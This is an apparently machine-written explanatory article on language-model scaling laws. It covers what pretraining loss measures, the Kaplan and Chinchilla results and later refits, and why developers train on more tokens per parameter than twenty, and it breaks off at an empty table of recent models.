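# Scaling laws and compute-optimal training: does lower pretraining loss make language models more truthful or more useful?

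## What pretraining loss measures and what a scaling law says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how far a model's prediction error will fall when its developers make it bigger, train it on more text or use more computation to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early set in 2020, and companies have since used such formulas to plan training runs and to justify very large spending on computing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed prediction error as a shared measure for comparing AI models and for setting limits on their development. Prediction error is easy to measure, but it is much harder to establish whether lowering it also makes a model more truthful, or more useful to the people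 who pay for it.

### Pretraining and its loss

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and computes a penalty. After a batch of predictions, it adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training can change) so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the true token, whatever the model predicted, then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Because the text already contains the correct answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can run the procedure over trillions of tokens.

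The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 1.39 for 0.25, and 4.61 for 0.01. The pretraining loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average penalty over all tokens, and lower is better. Because of the logarithm, one very low probability can outweigh several high ones. Three tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give an average of 1.23, not much better than giving every token a probability of 0.25.

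Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started solving open problems in mathematics. Those losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so perplexity fell by only just over 0.5 from GPT-3.5 to the later model.

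A loss figure depends heavily on the text it was measured on. Pachocki's numbers come from OpenAI's internal codebase, and code is far more regular than prose. Loss also depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to guess but fewer in number. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer, according to a statement by its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. When tokenizers differ, researchers can use bits per byte, which divides the total penalty (in base-2 logarithms) by the length of the text in bytes and so removes the most obvious effect of token length.

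No model, however large, can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. If a document records the tosses of a fair coin, a perfect predictor would give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and still incur a loss of 0.69 on every toss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) splits the loss into the entropy of the text, which depends only on the text, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which training can shrink. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls these the irreducible and the reducible loss.

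Nobody knows how high the floor is for OpenAI's test set, so small changes in loss are hard to interpret. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 5% of the reducible loss if the floor is zero, but 40% if the floor is 0.70. Pachocki therefore expects smaller gains in perplexity to accompany larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, which is a reasonable conjecture.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

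Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), and the training compute (C), which is the count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. They are tied together. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. The total is six operations per parameter per token, so

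C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the number of training tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. People seldom want only that. Given a question, a base model may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to favour answers that human raters prefer or that pass a program's check, such as the correct solution to a sum. The 2020 scaling laws describe only pretraining.

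### The power laws of 2020

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found lines of this kind for language models. Hestness and colleagues had reported regular scaling in deep learning in 2017, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits the OpenAI group of Kaplan and McCandlish with the first systematic power laws for language modelling. The group trained many transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the amount of text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion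 tokens. The group also varied the models' shape, the length of text they took in at once, and the number of tokens per training step.

Shape hardly mattered. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size mattered a great deal, and regularly. For models with enough data and training time the fit was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N leaves out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens (the trend was much cleaner without them). The formula puts a model of 150 million parameters at a loss of 2.74 and a model of 1.5 billion at 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for data and for compute, each on the condition that the other factors did not hold the model back. The percentages and multiples below follow from their exponents.

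| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, well divided | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

These returns diminish steeply. The regularity of the compute trend impressed people. It held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could use small training runs to estimate roughly what loss a much larger run would reach. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel, staying higher than the loss on text like the training data by a nearly constant amount.

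Kaplan and colleagues also found that, as compute C grew, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. The larger exponent for data in the table doesn't contradict this, because it describes models trained on limited text until they stop improving, whereas here compute is limited and text is plentiful. For this case, the group fitted a formula with one term for model size and another for the number of training steps. The second term shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for size, so further steps soon bring little benefit while a larger model continues to help. On these fits, the best policy was to stop training when the loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. This policy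 reached the same loss as training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, using 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute.

OpenAI followed the advice on dividing the budget when it trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The power law held over another hundredfold increase in compute, with perhaps a slight bend at the end. But the Chinchilla study of 2022 corrected the advice, recommending much more data for a given budget.

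These scaling laws are fitted formulas that cannot hold at every scale. They have no floor, so they predict zero loss for an infinitely large model, which Kaplan and colleagues knew to be impossible. They also pointed out that their laws eventually contradict each other. If data grows as slowly as they recommend, the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, where C is training compute, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two curves cross at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the scale is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. At least one of the laws must fail before that point.

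The group also had no theory of why the lines were straight. There are now candidate theories. For example, Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions. Without a settled theory, an extrapolation is only as good as the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes how the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each change the fitted law and the study's conclusions.

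### Loss, ability, truthfulness and usefulness

People who discuss scaling often conflate low loss, ability at a task, truthfulness and usefulness. Low loss means that the model gave high probabilities to the words people actually wrote. Ability at a task means getting the answer right when tested, such as saying that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Truthfulness means not asserting falsehoods, so a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know is truthful even though it lacks the ability. Usefulness depends on the user's purpose. A teacher who wants a quiz on the planets benefits only if the quiz saves more time than it takes to write the request and check the result.

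In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured how pretraining loss changes with compute. They left the question of whether lower loss makes a model more capable for later research. That question needs separate evidence, as does whether a more capable model makes more true statements and does more useful work.

A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that lower loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. But a model with a given loss can score very differently on two tests of general knowledge. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA and 30% of those in Natural Questions. Pachocki regards falling loss as the main source of new abilities, but concedes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

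The ranking of models can also change after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, and then fine-tunes them on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better afterwards, but in some groups of models with half a billion to a billion parameters, a model with lower loss did worse than one with higher loss. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result shows that the order can flip, but not how often it does in models the size of commercial systems.

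Truthfulness can vary more visibly without a matching change in loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive snapshots of two openly documented model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. They gave each model a prompt containing plainly true and plainly false claims with correct labels, then asked it to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true can label the plain claims correctly but will fail on the others. Performance swung back and forth between snapshots while the pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable. The test is deliberately simple and uses base models, so it provides little evidence about how often a finished chatbot misleads people.

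Usefulness is the furthest from what pretraining loss measures. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it misses what happens after pretraining, such as the large gain in ability when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which leaves its perplexity unchanged. A buyer also has to consider the price and speed of each answer and the harm an undetected mistake could do, which the loss does not measure.

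## How Chinchilla divided a training budget between model size and data

The largest language models in early 2022 had each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion. This matched Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) argued that such models were far too big for the compute used to train them. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this they built Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as much text.

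### Three estimates of the best model size

L(N, D) is the loss that a model with N parameters reaches after training on D tokens. With a fixed compute budget C, choosing N also determines D. A very large model uses up the budget on too little text to train its parameters well. A very small model can train on much more text but lacks the capacity to make full use of it. The loss is lowest at some size in between, and the problem is to find that size without training large models of every size.

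Hoffmann and colleagues assumed, as Kaplan's group had, that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a, and the best amount of data D as C^b. The exponents must add up to 1 because N times D is proportional to C. Kaplan's group had estimated a at 0.73. If a is 0.5, ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale. If a is above 0.5, the number of tokens per parameter falls as budgets grow.

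Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. One was to trace the lower envelope of many training curves. They trained models of fixed sizes, up to just over 10 billion parameters, four times each, with planned lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They then plotted loss against compute for all the runs. At any given amount of compute, the model with the lowest curve is the best size for that budget, at least among the sizes tried. The team found the best size at 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law to the results, which gave an exponent of 0.50 for model size.

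They also drew equal-compute profiles. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, they trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. They plotted final loss against model size, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. A power law fitted to the nine lowest points showed the best size growing as compute to the power of 0.49. This is probably the easiest of the methods to trust from the plot alone, since every point is a finished run and the minimum is visible. It has also become one of the most popular. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users.

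Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and would remain even with unlimited text. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The five constants were fitted to the measured losses by numerical search, using an error measure that gives little weight to outliers. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They imply an exponent for model size of about 0.46.

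All three estimates are far below 0.73. The equal-compute method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 on C4 (a collection of web pages) and 0.53 on GitHub code. But even small differences between exponents have larger effects as model size grows, so the three methods give different estimates for large models. The table shows the optimal number of training tokens for a model of a given size, as estimated by each method.

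| Parameters | Lower envelope | Equal-compute profiles | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |

The column for the lower envelope gave rise to the rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model needs about twenty training tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on more than ten times as much text as it was.

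### The optimal split as a formula

The fitted formula has the advantage that anyone can solve for the best split with school calculus. Replace D by C/6N, so that the loss depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of this curve the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

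The left side measures how much loss a small percentage increase in model size would remove, and the right side does the same for data. At the optimum the two are equal. If they weren't, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

So a = β/(α+β), and only the two exponents affect how the best split changes with scale. If β is larger than α, the benefit of extra text diminishes faster than the benefit of extra parameters, and a growing share of compute should go into model size. If they are equal, a is exactly 0.5.

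When the two exponents are equal, the coefficients A and B determine the best number of tokens per parameter, which is (B/A)^(1/α) at any budget. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both exponents to one third and shows that this fits the Chinchilla runs well, with the best model size growing as the square root of compute. The number of tokens per parameter is then the cube of B/A, and twenty corresponds to a B/A of about 2.7. Because B/A is cubed, an estimate of it that is 10% too high makes the recommended number of tokens per parameter about a third too high. A and B need not be the same for every kind of text or network design, so twenty is best regarded as a measurement made on particular models and data.

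### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations. At twenty tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so

5.76 × 10²³ = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

This gives N = 69 billion parameters and D = 1.4 trillion tokens. The team's three estimates for the same budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the top of the range for Chinchilla, partly for reasons of computing efficiency and partly because of how much text they had, and trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. (The two budgets match only roughly. By the 6ND shortcut Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher.)

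Putting both models into the fitted formula, with the published constants, gives the following losses.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total | 1.993 | 1.937 |

A larger model could have lowered Gopher's loss only slightly, while more text could have lowered it much further. Cutting the parameters to a quarter raises the loss by 0.03, and the additional text lowers it by 0.09. The net reduction is a little under 0.06, or 3% of the total loss, which means Chinchilla should give the correct next token about 6% more probability than Gopher does, on (geometric) average.

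The difference looks much bigger on exams. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school chemistry to international law, and guessing would score 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its score was above the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023, more than a year later. Average accuracy on 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. But the two models tied at 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense.

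The fall in loss looks small beside the rise in scores partly because the total loss includes 1.69 that no model can remove. Above that floor, the predicted loss falls from 0.30 to 0.25, or by about a fifth. Chinchilla also made about a fifth fewer mistakes on MMLU, though the formula doesn't require the two fractions to match. Averaging probably matters too, because the loss covers every token, including the many that both models predict easily, while an exam question can depend on a single fact.

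The split between model size and data does not fully explain Chinchilla's higher scores. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and the extra precision alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain some of the test material. The team raised this concern about its results on predicting text, such as the fall in perplexity from 7.75 to 7.16 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

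The experiment was still a hard test of the prediction, because Kaplan's advice implied that quartering a model's size while holding compute roughly constant would make it worse. The DeepMind team had the resources for only this one pair of large-scale runs. They also compared the two scaling laws at 10²¹ operations, where Kaplan's gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and their own gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model of each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

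### Why Kaplan's group had reached other advice

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start of training and then lower it along a planned schedule. Much of the improvement comes late, when the learning rate is low, so a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was designed to end there. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and read off losses along the way, which made short training runs look worse than they would have with schedules of matching length. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had biased the results towards larger models. They also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of their own had more than 500 million, and that the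 curve of lowest loss for each compute budget bends slightly as models grow.

The explanation is plausible. In DeepMind's tests, a schedule planned for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the final loss. But the team had not shown that a badly matched schedule changes which model size is best. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs, first imitating Kaplan's set-up and then removing its peculiarities one after another. Their results on a large collection of web text are below.

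| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer's compute included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The largest single step came from the way Kaplan and colleagues counted compute. They left out the output layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer uses a tiny share of the compute in a large model, but it used roughly 90% in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. Leaving it out made small models seem to need far less compute than they did.

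The next factor was warmup, the period when the learning rate is raised. Kaplan's schedule used about 1.6 billion tokens for it, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total, so those models had to train past their best stopping point to finish the warmup. At budgets large enough for the warmup not to matter, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, so nearly all the additional compute appeared to belong in model size.

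Hoffmann's team had thought it important to match the learning rate decay to each run, but doing so moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last step in the table reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate and no decay. The number of tokens per update made the difference in that step, because Kaplan's fixed value of about half a million left small models with only a few hundred updates. So Hoffmann's team was right about the best split but mostly wrong about why Kaplan's group had missed it. Decay is still worthwhile because it lowers the loss considerably, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

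Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same conclusion almost without training any models. They started from the Chinchilla formula and asked what Kaplan's group would have measured if the formula were true. First they related a model's total parameter count to its count without embeddings, which are the parameters that encode the vocabulary. In models like DeepMind's, embeddings make up half of the total when the rest of the network has about 10 million parameters, and a negligible share when it has several billion. Then they used the formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes, and left out the embeddings as Kaplan had done. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

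In a check using five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, the same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when every parameter was counted and 0.74 when the embeddings were left out.

Pearce and Song's method also explains why estimates of how fast loss falls with compute seem to conflict. The Kaplan group's fit that they examined has an exponent of 0.057, while in the Chinchilla formula the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.16 to 0.18. Kaplan's formula has no separate term for the loss that no model can remove, so its exponent describes the fall in total loss, most of which is irreducible. When Pearce and Song applied that formula and Kaplan's way of counting to the artificial curves, the exponent dropped to just under 0.07.

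Miscounting explains a bit over a third of the gap in Porian's experiments and nearly all of it in Pearce and Song's analysis. Most of this difference arises because the two papers set out to explain different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then corrected for the number of tokens per update and got 0.73. Porian's group tried to reproduce the uncorrected figure, so they needed more causes. They also used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song, which makes their work the better guide to warmup and tuning. Both papers agree that the 0.73 came from measurement practices that distort results for small models, and that the figure would have been lower if Kaplan's group had been able to train larger ones.

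An error of this kind has large effects when people extrapolate. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the recommended model 155 times larger, and an exponent of 0.50 makes it 32 times larger.

### Errors in the Chinchilla formula

In the DeepMind paper, the fitted formula put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, with about 60 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods supported a model like Chinchilla. The formula's exponent also had a strangely narrow uncertainty range, from 0.454 to 0.455.

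Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not released the data, so they recovered it from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that used extremely little text for their model size. The published formula fitted the remaining 240 badly.

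They found two causes. First, the search for the best constants stopped too early because the DeepMind code averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting small numbers triggered the program's stopping rule. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains the narrow margin, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Second, the paper rounded β from the fitted value of 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is in the hundreds of billions, this small change in its exponent inflates the data term by about 13%. With the printed exponents, the best model size for Gopher's budget falls from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion.

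| | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best size at Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |

The refitted formula recommends 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget, which is almost exactly Chinchilla's configuration. All three methods now agree, so the paper's main result is better supported than when it was published in 2022. The refit also reduces the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla from 0.06 to about 0.03, so Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain on MMLU accompanied an even smaller change in loss than the published constants imply. The refitted constants should also replace the published ones in other uses, such as estimating how unpredictable English text is.

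Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also noticed that the model sizes in the DeepMind paper don't match its descriptions of the models. The standard calculation from the number and width of the layers gave a parameter count different from the reported one for all 50 models, by 7% on average and 15% at most. The group repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near twenty tokens per parameter each time.

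They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to test how robust the result was. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves it constant across budgets. Random errors mostly add uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters has a larger effect because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones, so the best ratio rises or falls with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly this kind of error, which fits the explanation of Kaplan's result. The test shows that counting errors did not produce the twenty-to-one ratio, but it involved no new training runs and assumed that the form of the equation was correct.

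### How far the ratio of twenty to one can be trusted

The best-supported part of the Chinchilla result is that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Three methods, several text datasets and independent experiments by other groups support it. Google drew on it for its Gemini models, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, and theorists have begun to assume it. For example, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues assume exponents of one half and twenty tokens per parameter in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025).

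The figure of twenty tokens per parameter is less certain, especially at budgets much larger than Chinchilla's. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations. Hoffmann's team saw the best model size grow a little more slowly at the largest budgets it tested, which would favour smaller models and more text. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the best ratio also depends on data quality, with cleaner text favouring larger models and fewer tokens per parameter.

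Even the popular equal-compute method has a bias. Czech and colleagues applied it to noise-free artificial data calculated from the Chinchilla formula, and it still returned a slightly wrong answer. When α and β differ, the curve of loss against model size is lopsided, so the lowest point of the symmetrical parabola fitted to it lies a little to one side of the true minimum. This shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is still correct, but every recommended size is wrong by the same few per cent.

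The error can be larger in real experiments, because developers don't always centre their trial runs on the minimum. For the data that Meta published on its Llama 3 models, fitting parabolas led to a recommendation of about 60% more tokens than fitting the formula directly. Czech and colleagues estimate that this error would waste 6.5% of the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model, worth about $1.4 million. They recommend fitting the formula directly, using a more reliable search than DeepMind's.

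The formula may be wrong as well. It adds a term for size to a term for data, which implies that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two sets of training runs, one with 404 models and one of their own with 134. They found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum allows. The additive formula works well for balanced models but is off by several per cent for large models with little text and small models with a lot of it. Their alternative has one more constant, k:

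L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary more than halved the average error on models larger than those used for the fit. For runs that were larger in both model size and data, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the researchers' own set of runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other set. The algebra for the optimal split stays the same, but the fitted constants change, which changes the recommended ratio between model size and data. At the compute budgets of today's leading models, the two formulas disagree by a factor of 100.

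That alarming figure comes from extending both curves far beyond the runs they were fitted to, the largest of which used about 10²² operations. Where Videau and colleagues could compare the formulas with measured optima, theirs followed the trend more closely. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a law that also includes the number of training steps and the number of tokens per step. When this law is reduced to Chinchilla's form, it gives the same model sizes as a direct fit only over a narrow range of compute. These results mean that a developer planning a run thousands of times larger than the trial runs shouldn't take the ratio from a formula fitted to small models. They don't show that twenty tokens per parameter is wrong near the scale where DeepMind measured it.

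For a fixed training budget, loss rises only slightly if the model is moderately larger or smaller than the best size. At Gopher's budget, the refitted formula gives a loss only 0.005 above the minimum for a model half or twice the best size, a range of about 5 to 70 tokens per parameter. A well-divided budget could reach that same loss with roughly 16% less compute. For a model four times too large, as Gopher was, the saving would be about half. A developer who wants a smaller model because it is cheaper to run can therefore have one with only a slightly higher loss.

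## Why developers depart from twenty tokens per parameter

A model is compute-optimal when no other split of the same training compute between parameters and tokens would have given a lower loss. This definition counts only the cost of training, but a company with a popular model also pays for every token the model reads or writes for its users. The company may also run short of text, or find that better text lowers its costs more than a better split does. Each of these factors changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and most recent models are far from twenty.

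### The cost of running a model

Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the cost of training on one. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to DeepMind's calculation. They fix the loss that a developer wants and look for the model size N and number of training tokens D that reach it with the least total compute:

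6 × N × D + 2 × N × S,

where S is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. If S is small, the answer is close to Chinchilla's. As S grows, it pays to train a smaller model for longer. The table works through one of their cases, in which users send and receive 5 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for both models.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
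|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 199 |
| Training compute | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Compute for users' tokens | 3.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Total | 5.8 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 15% more compute to train but 16% less in total. It becomes the cheaper choice after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use. (The larger model has 52 tokens per parameter, not twenty, because Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. With Epoch AI's refitted constants, training is a smaller part of the bill and the same change of model size saves roughly 30%.)

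Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their top speed in training but only 1% when generating text. With that assumption and the hardware prices of the time, the cheapest model with the same loss had 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, or 1,400 per parameter. It cut the lifetime cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. A busy service can process many requests together and reach much more than 1% of top speed, so this saving is probably near the upper end of what developers can expect.

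These calculations assume that the Chinchilla formula still holds at over a thousand tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had tested it mostly below a hundred. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling throughout training, including for the smallest model, which they trained to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicted, so a developer who relied on that formula at an extreme ratio would get a somewhat worse model than planned. The developer also has to guess S before training starts, and if the model attracts few users, the additional training uses more compute than it saves later.

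Small models gain a further advantage when a developer lets them attempt a problem several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a large model succeeds 30% of the time and a model a quarter of its size succeeds 15% of the time. The small model can make four attempts with the compute the large model uses for one, which gives it a 48% chance of at least one success.

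Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this trade-off to the Chinchilla formula and fitted the new formula to 106 models. With a fixed compute budget for answering, the best models were much smaller and trained on many more tokens than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The group then trained such models and found that they did better than models that followed Chinchilla's rule, given the same budget for answers. The overtrained models all had under a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the measure suits work where a program can pick out the correct answer, such as code with tests. The overtrained models were harder to fine-tune but kept their advantage afterwards.

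### Ratios in recent models

The ratio is harder to define for current models, because many are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, those that process a given token, which can be far fewer than the total. The developers of A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, increased the number of experts from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameters at 33 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

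The following ratios come from the figures in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
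|---|---|---|---|---|---|
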